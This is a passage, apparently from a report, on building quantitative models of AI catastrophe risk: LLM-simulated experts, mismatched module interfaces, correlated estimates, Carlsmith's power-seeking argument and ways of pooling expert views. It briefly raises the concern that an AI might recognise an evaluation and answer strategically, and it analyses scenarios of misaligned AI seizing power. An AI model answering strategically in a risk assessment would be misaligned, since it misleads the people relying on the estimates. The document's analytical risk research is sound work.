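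The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, a subject with far more data than AI risk. Under high warming, both language models' medians for 2050 were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. Their medians for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6, so disagreement over distant forecasts also occurs on questions that aren't about AI.

### Priors and well-documented subjects

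In related work, statisticians have tried using language models to supply a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the data. In *AutoElicit* (2024), Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi used language models to generate priors for predictive statistical models. According to Jackson and colleagues, human experts can improve these priors by adding what they know in ordinary language. The method worked on structured problems such as classifying patients, where each variable has a clear meaning, but a variable such as "effectiveness of attackers' planning" is much more open to interpretation.

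In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) instructed language models to play an expert and return a distribution in a fixed form. In one experiment, on December weather in 25 cities, they calculated how many real observations a simple statistical model would need to predict the weather as well as the language model's prior did. This measure is useful because it expresses the language model's knowledge as an amount of data.

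They also measured confidence by adding the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which gives roughly the number of observations the prior is worth. If this number is too large, the prior has too much influence, as happens with overconfident human experts. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary of the findings, the priors can be informative, but they favour contexts well represented in the training data and differ between language models.

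For cyber risk, this bias probably favours attacks that companies and journalists report in detail. State espionage gets less coverage, and a successful operation may get none. Human experts share this bias to some extent, but a specialist with access to confidential cases can partly correct for it.

### AI systems as judges of AI risk

The circularity objection is that an AI system may be a poor judge of the dangers of AI systems. Jackson and colleagues warn that the estimator has the same design as the technology it assesses, and that more capable systems may recognise an evaluation and give biased or strategic answers.

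In SaferAI's study, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench to represent the best current AI for the parameters tied to that benchmark. They then used the same model to estimate how much an AI system at that level would help criminals. Its low estimates do not show a bias in its own favor, because the prompt described a hypothetical system by the hardest task that system could solve, and Quarks and colleagues had found that simulated experts resemble the more cautious humans. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same developer, gave higher estimates than humans did for highly capable AI.

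An AI system can also be biased without a motive. It may misjudge its own abilities or repeat claims about AI risk from its training data. If one language model supplies numbers for several modules, its bias is a common cause that shifts them all together. A builder could look for strategic answers by asking the same question about AI systems attributed to different developers, but this would not reveal a bias that applies equally to all AI systems.

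In practice, the alternative to using a language model is often no estimate at all. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* justifies using language models on the grounds that few people understand both AI and the particular danger. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round human study takes three to four months, with fees that can reach several hundred dollars an hour per expert. Their simulated panels are easy to rerun. When they gave GPT-5.1 more recent ice-sheet observations, its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Murray and colleagues add that simulated experts would be useful even if they only matched human forecasters, because their lower cost would allow many more estimates.

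Human review answers only part of the objection. SaferAI's reviewer only partly corrected one of the altered baseline values, and a reviewer checking thousands of plausible-looking estimates will probably correct even less. Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust human experts more than language models, even where the models forecast equally well.

It makes more sense to draft the whole model with simulated experts, then work out which numbers affect the result most and ask human experts about those. On present evidence, human estimates should take priority for open-ended quantities and for questions about AI systems much more capable than today's.

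### Whether automation makes interfaces safer

A language model that extracts every module could use the same names and definitions throughout, which human authors rarely do. But it could give one name to two different things. Suppose one text gives a 60% chance of "advanced AI" by 2040, meaning AI that can do most office work. Another gives a 20% chance of catastrophe given "advanced AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans at everything. If the language model merges the two claims, the combined risk estimate is 12%. If catastrophe requires the second kind of AI, and the first kind has only a one in three chance of leading to the second by 2040, the correct figure is 4%.

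A reader of the original texts might notice that they define a term differently, but the merged graph has only one label for it. The software should therefore build a graph from each text separately and keep the author's definition beside each term, so that a person can compare definitions before merging the graphs.

Language models can also interpret the same wording differently. In Pinter's survey, different models counted different kinds of behaviour as diversion. Lorenz and Fritz found another case when they repeated SaferAI's ransomware study. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but in both panels four of the five simulated experts started from the average over all victims, $165,000 (30% of $550,000). If the next part of a model multiplied this by 30% again,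 it would count the refusals twice.

After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median and rose to 1.7 times it at the highest level. The written reasoning made the cause easy to find, and the panels were easy to rerun, which supports the claim that automation can help repair an interface. But most of the simulated experts misread the original question in the same way, so the spread of their answers did not reveal the problem. Comparison with the human estimates did, and eight of SaferAI's nine cyber models have no human estimates of uplift.

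## Finding and repairing mismatched assumptions between modules

An interface mismatch seldom stops a model from running, so a builder has to search for mismatches. The misread ransom question, for example, produced plausible numbers that most of the simulated experts agreed on. Two modules may define a quantity differently, or make different assumptions about the state of the world or how people behave. Connecting the modules can also introduce errors, by reducing a distribution to one number, cutting a feedback loop or counting the same factor twice.

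### Definitions, units and dates

Here is an invented example of a mismatched definition. A forecaster expects AI systems to be able to do a certain job in 2030, at 100 times the cost of a human worker. The cost then falls tenfold a year, so it reaches the human level in 2032. The input to the economist's module should be the year in which AI becomes as cheap as a human worker, but the input is 2030, so the modelled boom starts two years too early. If the boom multiplies output by 1.2 each year, the module's figure for 2035 is 44% too high.

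Adding two years to the date would work only for that rate of decline. If the cost fell threefold a year, it would take more than four years to reach the human level. It is safer to pass the cost forecast to the economist's module and calculate the year there.

Modules can also differ in the concepts they use. *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) presents an Analytica model that members of the MTAIR project built from Carlsmith's six probabilities. Carlsmith's argument is about "APS" systems, which combine advanced capabilities with planning and strategic awareness. A comment on the article describes a workshop in which research fellows compared APS with *transformative AI* and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Forecasters define transformative AI by its effect on the world, such as very fast economic growth, and usually define AGI by performance on tests. An APS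 system needs human-like ability only at tasks that would help it take power.

Researchers disagree about the order in which APS systems, AGI and transformative AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably arrive before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while Matthew Barnett expects them after AGI but before transformative AI. A builder who needs a date for APS systems therefore can't add a fixed number of years to an AGI forecast, because APS systems might come first. Most published forecasts are about AGI, so the fellows worried that people would stay too close to those dates. They suggested replacing "advanced capabilities" with measurable skills, such as hacking or economic manipulation.

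The 2023 model also doesn't use the end date in its calculations. The default period ends in 2070, but users can choose another one, enter their own probabilities and average them with those of Carlsmith's reviewers. Someone estimating probabilities for the period to 2100 would then be averaging estimates for two different periods, and nothing in the calculation would show the mismatch.

Comparing figures from two fields can mislead when the fields count the same thing differently. GATE measures training in effective compute, while hardware engineers count the operations that chips actually perform. Epoch AI's *GATE* paper cites research showing that the time needed to move data can severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. By default, GATE requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP for full automation, but extra inference can supply part of that total, which leaves a training run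 of 10^34 effective FLOP. With software at its ceiling of 10,000 times today's efficiency, the chips would have to perform only 10^30 operations. The limit might still matter at that scale, but comparing the two published figures directly would make the requirement seem at least 300,000 times higher than the limit.

A single index can also omit a distinction that the next module depends on. Epoch AI acknowledges that effective compute does not distinguish algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing tasks from those that make new tasks possible, so automation could come earlier or later than GATE predicts.

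### Different worlds and different behaviour

Two specialists can agree on every definition and still have different circumstances in mind. In a second invented example, a safety specialist thinks an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a serious failure if its developer completes all the planned tests, and a 40% chance if not. The specialist passes on only the 10%. Another module, on competition between companies, gives a 70% chance that the developer will cut testing short. The risk is then

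0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%

or about three times the figure that the joined model would use. Neither specialist has made a mistake about their own subject.

The workshop fellows found a more complicated case in Carlsmith's argument. Estimating the probability of its fourth step, large-scale damage from misaligned APS systems, requires averaging over several possible worlds. In one, people already use aligned APS systems for defence. In another, earlier accidents have led to a strong response. In others, a misaligned system improves too quickly for anyone to react, or progress is slow but every system is misaligned. The previous step, that alignment is hard, does not determine which of these worlds applies, because a careful developer could succeed where a reckless competitor fails. Two reviewers who give different probabilities for the fourth step may have pictured different worlds.

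Assumptions about behaviour are harder to notice because they are often built into a module's equations. Suppose a builder takes the date of automation from GATE, whose planner foresees the future, and uses it in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model in which nobody's capability is known. Companies in the joined model would foresee the future when they invest, but wouldn't know any company's capability when they choose their precautions.

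Competition also divides computing power. If three equal companies shared the chips that GATE's planner would put into one training run, the largest run would be a third as big. In GATE, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about 15% of tasks, so the split would reduce the automated share by about 7 percentage points once automation was under way.

Competition between companies does not necessarily make GATE's dates too early. In a review of the model published by Epoch AI, an economist points out that companies in a winner-take-all market may invest too much in the short run to strengthen their claim on a monopoly. Research spillovers reduce investment, and the builder would have to model the companies to find out which effect is larger. Epoch AI adds that GATE cannot show how market concentration affects whether a company releases a new capability or holds it back, and a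 safety module needs information about such decisions.

### Averages in place of distributions

Passing on a single number can distort the result even when both modules use the same definitions and conditions. In a third invented example, the chance of failure is 50% if takeoff lasts less than a year and 10% otherwise. The forecaster gives a 30% chance that takeoff lasts six months and a 70% chance that it lasts three years. The correct risk is

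0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%

The mean duration is 2.25 years. If the forecaster passes on only this mean, the safety module treats takeoff as slow and returns 10%, which is too low. Using only the mean can also make the result too high. With a 60% chance of three months and a 40% chance of 18 months, the mean is nine months, so the module would return 50% when the correct answer is 34%.

The median can be even more misleading. In the 2023 MTAIR model, steadily increasing the uncertainty around Carlsmith's six probabilities lowered the median result from his overall estimate of 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. This happens because multiplying several very uncertain numbers usually gives a small result and occasionally a large one. If Carlsmith had written the argument as a list of problems that people must solve to survive, adding uncertainty would have pushed the median towards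 catastrophe instead.

The lower median is no reason to feel safer. As the article explains, the probability of a single event is the mean of the distribution over possible estimates, and this mean stays the same if the six inputs are independent. The spread does matter for other questions. For example, greater uncertainty about the factors that produce alien civilisations raises the chance that there are no others in our galaxy, because that chance is the probability that their number falls below one. The right summary to send therefore depends on what the receiving module will do with it.

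### Cut loops and double counting

The fourth invented example concerns feedback. A subsidy lets companies buy 10 extra units of computing power. The AI systems that run on them raise output enough to pay for 5 more units, which pay for another 2.5, and so on. Each addition leads to another that is smaller by a factor of *g* = 0.5. As with Pinter's multiplier, the total effect is 1 / (1 − *g*) times the original, so the subsidy eventually adds 20 units. A builder who runs the computing module once and passes the result to the economic module, but never feeds the economic result back, will count only 10 units, half the total. If *g* were 0.9, the builder would count only a tenth of the total.

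Loops can also reduce a change. Suppose each increase in computing power causes accidents, and the resulting regulation removes half as much computing power as the increase added. Then *g* is −0.5, the subsidy adds only 6.7 units in the end, and cutting the loop overstates the subsidy's effect by 50%.

In GATE, output feeds back into investment, but a builder who borrows from the model can easily lose this feedback. If the builder runs GATE's first module on its own with a fixed path of spending, the computing power it calculates will no longer respond to the economy. Copying GATE's path of computing power into a risk model causes the same problem, because an accident in the risk model then cannot reduce investment.

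Double counting often happens when two modules each include a reasonable adjustment for the same thing. The 2023 model combines Carlsmith's argument with "outside-view" considerations, such as the poor record of long-range predictions about technology. Suppose a reviewer works through Carlsmith's steps and gets 10%, but enters 5% because arguments of this kind often turn out to be wrong. If the outside view alone suggests 1%, giving the two sides equal weight, as the workshop fellows recommended, produces an estimate of 3%. With the reviewer's original 10%, it would have been 5.5%. The 3% estimate counts the same doubt twice, once in the reviewer's reduction to 5% and again in the outside view.

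The fellows also discussed whether Carlsmith's milestone of $1 trillion in damage should include spending on defence. If it does, and an economic module separately subtracts defence spending from output, the combined model will count that spending twice.

A builder could make a similar mistake with Potlogea and Ho's less extreme version of GATE. Their adjustments already partly represent how real companies behave, so adding a module of competing companies fitted to the same spending data would count that behaviour twice.

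### Writing the interface down

The basic repair is a written specification for every interface. The record that a builder keeps for an expert's estimate covers one side, and an interface specification also has to state what the receiving module needs. In the three-module example, the specification for the forecaster's date might look like this:

| Entry | What the two specialists agree |
|---|---|
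| Quantity | The first year in which AI systems can do 90% of the tasks in AI research |
| Price | No more than a researcher's pay for the same task, in 2026 dollars |
| World | No major war and no legal limit on the size of training runs |
| Behaviour | At least three competing companies, which see one another's test results but not their plans |
| Form | 10,000 simulated futures, each with a date, a price and a number of companies |
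| Feedback | The economist's module sends back investment for each year |
| Already included | The effect of export controls on chips |
| Limits | Not for use after 2040 |

The two specialists should fill in the table separately, then compare answers. If the forecaster writes it and the economist only approves it, the economist may read their own meaning into each entry. Another easy check is to ask the economist to work through one or two extreme inputs. If they are given "2027" and assume that every researcher is replaced immediately, they have probably overlooked the time companies need to install the chips.

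Common vocabularies reduce this work. Builders of cyber models can take definitions from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control, harmful manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They add that modellers who share parts of their models need to agree on common concepts and on how to maintain them.

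### Repairing the joins

When modules assume different conditions, the builder can run them all on the same small set of scenarios. In the testing example, the scenarios would be full testing and shortened testing, and the competition module would supply the probability of each. The builder then has to ask the safety specialist for a separate estimate in each scenario, because scaling up the original 10% would only be a guess at what the specialist would have said.

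Sometimes modelers need to change the question. Several workshop fellows wanted to split Carlsmith's third step into the chance that someone builds a misaligned APS system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. They also wanted a variable for whether developers would notice misalignment, since this affects whether developers deploy the system. With those variables, a module on competition could change the deployment decision without changing the technical difficulty of alignment.

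Instead of passing only an average, a module should pass the whole distribution, preferably as matched draws. If cheap AI systems tend to arrive late, each simulated future should keep its date and price together. Passing the two distributions separately would combine early dates with low prices far too often. Similarly, in MTAIR's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the takeoff modules receive the kind of HLMI along with its date.

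The builder can restore a feedback loop by running the modules in turn until they agree. Energy researchers do this with models that are too large to merge. *Decarbonisation of industry and the energy system* (2024) joins a model of industry, which calculates how much electricity and hydrogen factories use, to a model of the energy system, which calculates the prices. Under their written stopping rule, the researchers alternate between the two until the average electricity price changes by less than 0.1 euros from one round to the next and the average hydrogen price by less than 0.01. The rule also limits the change in consumption, added up over the modelled years, to one terawatt-hour times the number of regions.

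A small change between rounds does not always mean that the answer is close. In the subsidy example, the total is within 1% of its final value after seven rounds, but with *g* at 0.9 this would take 44. A round that adds one unit of computing power would then be followed by nine more units over later rounds, so stopping once changes fall below one unit could leave the total almost nine units too low. The builder should estimate *g* from the ratio of successive changes before choosing a tolerance.

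Iterating between models also requires harmonising them in some respects first. *Bidirectional coupling of a long-term integrated assessment model REMIND v3.0.0* (2022) joins REMIND, which covers the economy and energy over the long term, to DIETER, which models the power sector hour by hour. Each model uses the other's previous results as inputs. The researchers used simplified versions of the models to derive seven conditions under which both can produce the same yearly decisions. Even a perfect match would show only that the models are consistent with each other, since both could share a wrong assumption.

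GATE's planner maximises everyone's welfare, and running more rounds won't make it act like a group of competing companies. The builder has to replace the planner, which GATE's modular design makes easier. A model of competing companies could determine how much each one invests, GATE's first module could convert that investment into effective compute, and the economic module could return the companies' revenue. Epoch AI has left a market version of GATE for later work, partly because it would have to assume a particular market structure.

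### Disagreements that remain after repair

Some mismatches come from real disagreements about the world. The fellows thought that the terms "transformative AI" and "APS" include assumptions about how much power intelligence gives its owner, what would slow down automation, and how people would respond. An economist and a safety researcher who agree on the wording of every definition can still disagree about whether an AI system that does all office work could also take control of a country. Anyone converting one term into the other would have to take a position on that question.

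Another dispute is about what happens by default. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to be true. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares lists many things that must all go right for humanity to survive. When the probabilities are single numbers, either version is easy to rewrite as the other. But the two sides also have different expectations about people. Soares expects alignment to be very hard and doubts that efforts to reduce the danger will work. Others think that societies usually muddle through, and that warnings of the form "this will happen unless we act" are poor predictions because people do act. The builder can record this difference in a written specification but can't use the specification to determine which side is right.

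A few of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to accept his six-step structure, so the 2023 model has no total for them. Filling the gap with an average of the other reviewers' answers would hide that reluctance, which is the most important part of their view.

The best answer is again to build separate versions of the disputed module and show both results. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models because differences between their outputs reveal which structural assumptions matter most. They also suggest averaging the outputs, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can weight each model by its past accuracy, and models of AI catastrophe have no such record. Averaging with arbitrary weights would combine results that the builder had good reason to keep separate.

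### Whether mismatch makes the combined number meaningless

There are serious reasons to ignore the output of any joined model of AI risk. The builders of the 2023 model themselves write that arguments about AI risk often rest on "mutually incongruous conceptual frameworks". Errors at different interfaces can also multiply. In the invented examples, the mistakes about testing, averages and feedback changed the answer by factors of 3.1, 2.2 and 2. A model that contained all three in one chain could be wrong by a factor of about 14 and would still give a single percentage. Readers could not treat that percentage even as a lower bound, because some mismatches raise the estimate and others lower it.

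Keeping the reports separate does not avoid the problem, however, because an official who reads a forecast of AGI and then an estimate of the danger from APS systems will combine them anyway, without any specification. Joining the modules forces someone to ask whether one author's output is the quantity the other needs. At the workshop on the 2023 model, for example, the fellows noticed the conflict between definitions while working through the model's steps. Jackson and colleagues likewise think building a model is useful before it contains any numbers, because it clarifies assumptions and shows where evidence is missing.

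The builders of the 2023 model also cite a success outside AI. For decades, environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued about what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. A project called Rigs-to-Reefs introduced a shared model that focused the argument on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan that later became law. This supports the claim that a joint model can help people with very different views reach agreement. It is weaker evidence for AI, because the platforms already existed and the parties were choosing between known options. Agreement on a plan also does not show that the model's numbers were right.

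Joining modules does not automatically expose every inconsistency, so someone has to examine each interface. The fellows' objections came after the 2023 model was public, and the two values for the returns to research appeared in GATE's paper and documentation without disrupting the charts.

That person can often calculate how much a mismatch could change the result before repairing it. In the three-module example, the forecaster and the economist might mean different things by "early". But if the date affects the danger only through the speed of the handover, and the other modules' numbers are right, the result will stay between 4.4% and 7.6% whatever the probability of an early date.

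The other interface has no such protection. If the safety specialist's 10% for a fast handover assumed full testing, and the figures from the testing example apply, the 10% becomes 31% and the overall risk rises from just under 6% to about 15%. The builder should therefore check this assumption with the safety specialist before spending a week on the definition of "early".

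## Combining estimates that depend on one another

Even when every interface is clearly specified, a model builder can get the wrong overall probability by treating related estimates as independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a 50% chance. The chance that both happen is 25% if the steps are independent, 50% if they always occur together, and zero if each rules out the other. With six such steps, the chance is 1.6% if they are independent, but it can be as high as 50% if they are not.

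Dependence has the opposite effect when either step alone is enough to cause disaster. If two routes to disaster are independent and each has a 50% chance of occurring, there is a 75% chance that at least one occurs. If they always occur together or not at all, the chance is only 50%. So when steps tend to occur together, assuming independence underestimates the risk from a long chain of required steps and overestimates the risk from a list of alternative routes.

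### Common causes in AI risk

Steps in AI risk models are often correlated because they share causes, such as the general ability of AI systems, the skill of attackers and the competence of governments. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the others pass each step 10% of the time. Each step then succeeds 50% of the time overall. Attackers complete both steps 41% of the time (half of 81% plus half of 1%), compared with the 25% that multiplying the two overall rates would give.

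The usual fix is to add the attacker's skill to the graph as a parent of both steps. If nobody can identify the shared cause, a builder can use a *copula*, a formula that sets how strongly the variables move together without changing each one's own distribution. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes both methods, though SaferAI's models omit copulas for simplicity. Simpler models often use neither method. Jackson and colleagues cite as examples some models based on FAIR, a well-established framework for quantifying cyber risk.

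SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they still leave out one dependency, between the number of attackers and their chance of success. Easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose AI is equally likely to make an attack easy, with 1,000 attempts a year and a 20% success rate, or to leave it hard, with 200 attempts and a 5% success rate. The expected number of successes a year is half of 200 plus half of 10, or 105. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives 600 × 12.5%, or 75.

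SaferAI draws all the parameters from one expert at a time, which only partly solves this problem. This keeps a pessimist's high numbers together, but the simulation still draws each parameter separately from within that expert's answers. An expert who is unsure whether AI will help criminals at all would expect the parameters to be high together or low together, and separate draws ignore that connection.

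### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from APS systems, the capable, planning and strategically aware AI systems described earlier.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
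| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

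Each of these probabilities takes the earlier steps as given, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The 40% for the fifth step is the chance that humanity loses power in a world where misaligned systems have already caused enormous damage. Carlsmith puts the chance of reaching that point and then losing power at about 5%. If he had entered 5% for the fifth step instead of 40%, he would have counted the first four steps twice, and the total would have been about 0.6%. If all six numbers were unconditional, the total could be anything from 0% to 40%, depending on how the steps were related.

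The estimate for the fifth step is conditional on the earlier steps, which could push it in either direction. Someone judging the fifth step has to imagine that developers deployed dangerous systems despite the warnings, which suggests weak institutions. But a trillion dollars of damage would also frighten people. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and points out that nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

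In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Modest changes to several steps can produce a revision of that size. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46%, for example, doubles the total. Someone who becomes slightly more worried about AI in general might well revise all five in this way.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, which he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying the probabilities of six stages, each roughly 50%. Trump won. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages all clearly depended on popularity, so a candidate popular enough to survive the first few would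 probably survive the rest.

The objection has three parts. People don't revise their view of the world enough when told to assume the earlier stages happened. They are also reluctant to give probabilities near 100%, and six steps at 90% each multiply to only 53%. Finally, a list of necessary steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

Soares raises this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* and gives his own probabilities for a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. He assigns 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. He suspects this is still too low, partly because of the fallacy and partly because a catastrophe could happen without meeting all three conditions. For example, someone might accidentally deploy a misaligned system that didn't look attractive to deploy.

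*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related complaint about the framing. Carlsmith's steps describe how a catastrophe could happen, which the review argues may bias him, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates. It suggests asking instead how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

In the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that not dividing an argument into steps has its own danger, because it can hide how many things must all be true. His three-step version also gives about 5%, so the number of steps doesn't seem to have driven his result. This is weak evidence, though, because he already knew the six-step total when he chose the three probabilities. A better test would randomly assign people to one of the two versions and compare the groups' totals.

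The objection also can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%. Both totals are for three steps, and Soares thinks each step is likely. The two men disagree about AI, and dividing the argument differently wouldn't change that.

### Drawing answers from a survey

Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a 2022 contest, that analysts had overlooked the uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's steps. Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three websites where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey removed the 2070 deadline and separated AI that escapes human control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

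The computer then randomly picked one participant's answer to the first question, another's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied them. Bates repeated this 5,000 times, using a method that other researchers had used to estimate the number of alien civilisations. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline estimate was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% when Bates ignored the uncertainty.

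Low totals are common because one low estimate is enough to produce them. If one step has a probability of 10%, the total can't exceed 10%, however high the others are. Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that funders should spend more on finding out whether we do.

The 1.6% is a *geometric mean of odds*. One converts each total to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the square root for two totals or the cube root for three, and converts the result back to a probability. This is a reasonable summary of forecasts, but like the median it doesn't give the chance of a catastrophe, which is the ordinary mean. If half of all possible worlds have a 1% risk and half have a 49% risk, the chance is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%.

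The other problem is that the computer drew each answer independently. One reader of the essay imagined two people, one who gives 10% for all six steps and one who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the computer instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%. Most of these mixtures combine the first person's optimism about some steps with the second person's pessimism about others, a view that neither holds.

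Bates had already listed correlated parameters as a weakness of the method, and in response to comments gave the results with each participant's answers kept together:

| Summary of the totals | Answers mixed between participants | Each participant's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Missing answers explain some of the difference between the columns, but the pattern is what we would expect if people who worry about one step also worry about others. The two choices together change the result by a factor of about ten. Bates considered the change from 1.6% to 2.3% tolerable when the estimates themselves are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The low-risk finding partly holds, because the geometric mean is still far below the ordinary mean.

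Even so, the finding is about opinions. When participants disagree, the spread of their answers shows how the group is divided, which may not match the real chances of living in a safe or a dangerous world. In this survey, the self-described experts gave humanity only about a one in four chance of containing a misbehaving AI system, while the others thought the odds were roughly even. This difference explained most of the gap between the two groups' totals.

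The survey also bears on the multiple-stage fallacy. Participants' direct estimates of the overall risk roughly matched the product of their six answers, so dividing the question didn't seem to lower their estimates much. But they answered everything in one sitting and may have adjusted some answers to fit others.

### Why the order of pooling matters

Pooling the answers of even two experts raises the same problem. Suppose expert A gives 90% for the first step and 10% for the second, and expert B gives 10% and 90%. Both think the steps are independent, so each puts the chance of a catastrophe at 9%. If a builder averages their answers for each step and then multiplies the averages, each step comes to 50% and the total to 25%, which neither expert believes.

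If one expert is more worried about both steps, averaging each step separately makes the risk look too low instead, as in the earlier example of SaferAI's simulation.

The size of the gap follows a simple rule. Let *w* be the weight on the first expert, *a*₁ and *a*₂ that expert's probabilities, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ the second expert's. Then

average of the totals − product of the averages = *w*(1 − *w*)(*a*₁ − *b*₁)(*a*₂ − *b*₂)

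For experts A and B this is 0.25 × 0.8 × (−0.8), or −16 percentage points. The gap is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the two agree about at least one of the steps. Otherwise, averaging the views of two experts who both believe the steps are independent produces a combined view in which the steps are dependent.

Pooling step by step goes wrong only because the builder keeps the old weights after assuming that the first step happened. If the first step happens, A's forecast looks much better than B's, so the builder should move from equal weights to 90% on A and 10% on B. The chance of the second step is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%, and 50% × 18% brings the total back to 9%.

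Geometric pooling doesn't avoid the problem, because its result depends on how finely the builder divides the outcomes. The builder takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Pooling the four combinations of the two steps keeps the steps independent but gives a 25% probability of catastrophe. Pooling only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gives 9%.

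The better order depends on why the experts disagree. If each has a consistent picture of how AI will develop, the builder should multiply each expert's estimates together first, then average the results. This applies to most disputes about loss of control, where the same people tend to be worried about several steps. But if the experts guess at each step separately, with unrelated errors, averaging the estimates for each step first cancels some of the errors before they are multiplied.

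Averaging each step first also makes sense when different people understand different steps. An economist may know how fast companies adopt AI but have only a vague idea of how to contain it. The economist's estimate for the whole chain would then be of little use, so the builder should ask each group about its own module. A builder who can't tell which case applies can calculate the total both ways. If the two totals lead to different decisions, the experts' written reasons may show whether one underlying belief explains several of their answers.

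### When separate panels can each own a module

Asking each group about its own module creates a new difficulty, because nobody is then responsible for the whole. The statisticians Jim Smith, Martine Barons and Manuele Leonelli have studied this problem in what they call *integrating decision support systems*, with applications to nuclear emergencies and food security. A panel of experts looks after each module, and the system combines the panels' probabilities to compare possible decisions. In plain terms, the theory has five main conditions:

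| Condition | What it requires | Do AI risk models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared frame | All panels accept the same variables and arrows, the same options and the same measure of harm | Most easily when one team draws the whole graph, as in MTAIR |
| Delegation | Everyone accepts each panel's probabilities for its own module | Doubtful for loss of control, where sceptics and worried specialists don't accept each other's judgment |
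| Adequacy | The numbers from the panels are enough to calculate the expected result of every option | Often not at first, but builders can check and correct it |
| Panel independence | Learning the true values in one module wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about the values in another | Rarely, because the general ability of AI affects most modules |
| Separable evidence | Each body of evidence divides into parts that inform one module each | Yes for many laboratory tests, but not for real accidents |

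If all five hold, the panels can work separately and revise their own modules as evidence arrives. The combined result will be *coherent*, meaning it matches what one rational person would calculate from the same beliefs. It could still be wrong, since the theory doesn't make any panel's numbers more accurate.

Panel independence allows one module's output to strongly affect another's. In the three-module example, the date of automated research can change the speed of the handover from human to AI researchers without violating independence. Independence fails if evidence that the forecaster has underestimated AI would also make the safety specialist raise the 10% chance of failure after a fast handover. The builder would then need to add a variable for the general ability of AI. One panel would estimate it, and the others would give their numbers for each of its possible values.

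Separable evidence is harder to arrange. Suppose that AI systems have a 50% chance of being more capable than expected, that developers independently have a 50% chance of being careless, and that either problem is enough to cause an accident. After an accident, three of the four combinations remain possible and are equally likely. Each panel, looking only at its own module, would correctly raise the probability of its own problem to 67%. Multiplying the two gives a 44% chance that both problems exist, but the correct figure is 33%. The two modules are now dependent, since evidence that the developers were careless would make it less likely that the system was more capable than expected, so the panels have to analyse such an accident together.

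SaferAI's elicitation avoids some of these conditions by asking the same experts about every parameter in a model. The experts don't have to accept another panel's numbers, but they do have to answer questions outside their field. Few people could answer every question well for a model that covers AI research, economics and international politics.

### Stopping a poor module from distorting a good one

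In a full Bayesian calculation, the data in each module of a joined model can influence the estimates in the others. This is useful when all the modules are sound, but it also means that a poor module can distort the estimates of a good one. The statistician Martyn Plummer analysed an example from medicine. One module uses surveys to estimate how common infection with the human papillomavirus is in 13 countries, and a second uses those infection rates to explain rates of cervical cancer. The second module's equation is too simple and fits the cancer data badly, so the full calculation shifts the infection rates away from the survey results to improve the fit.

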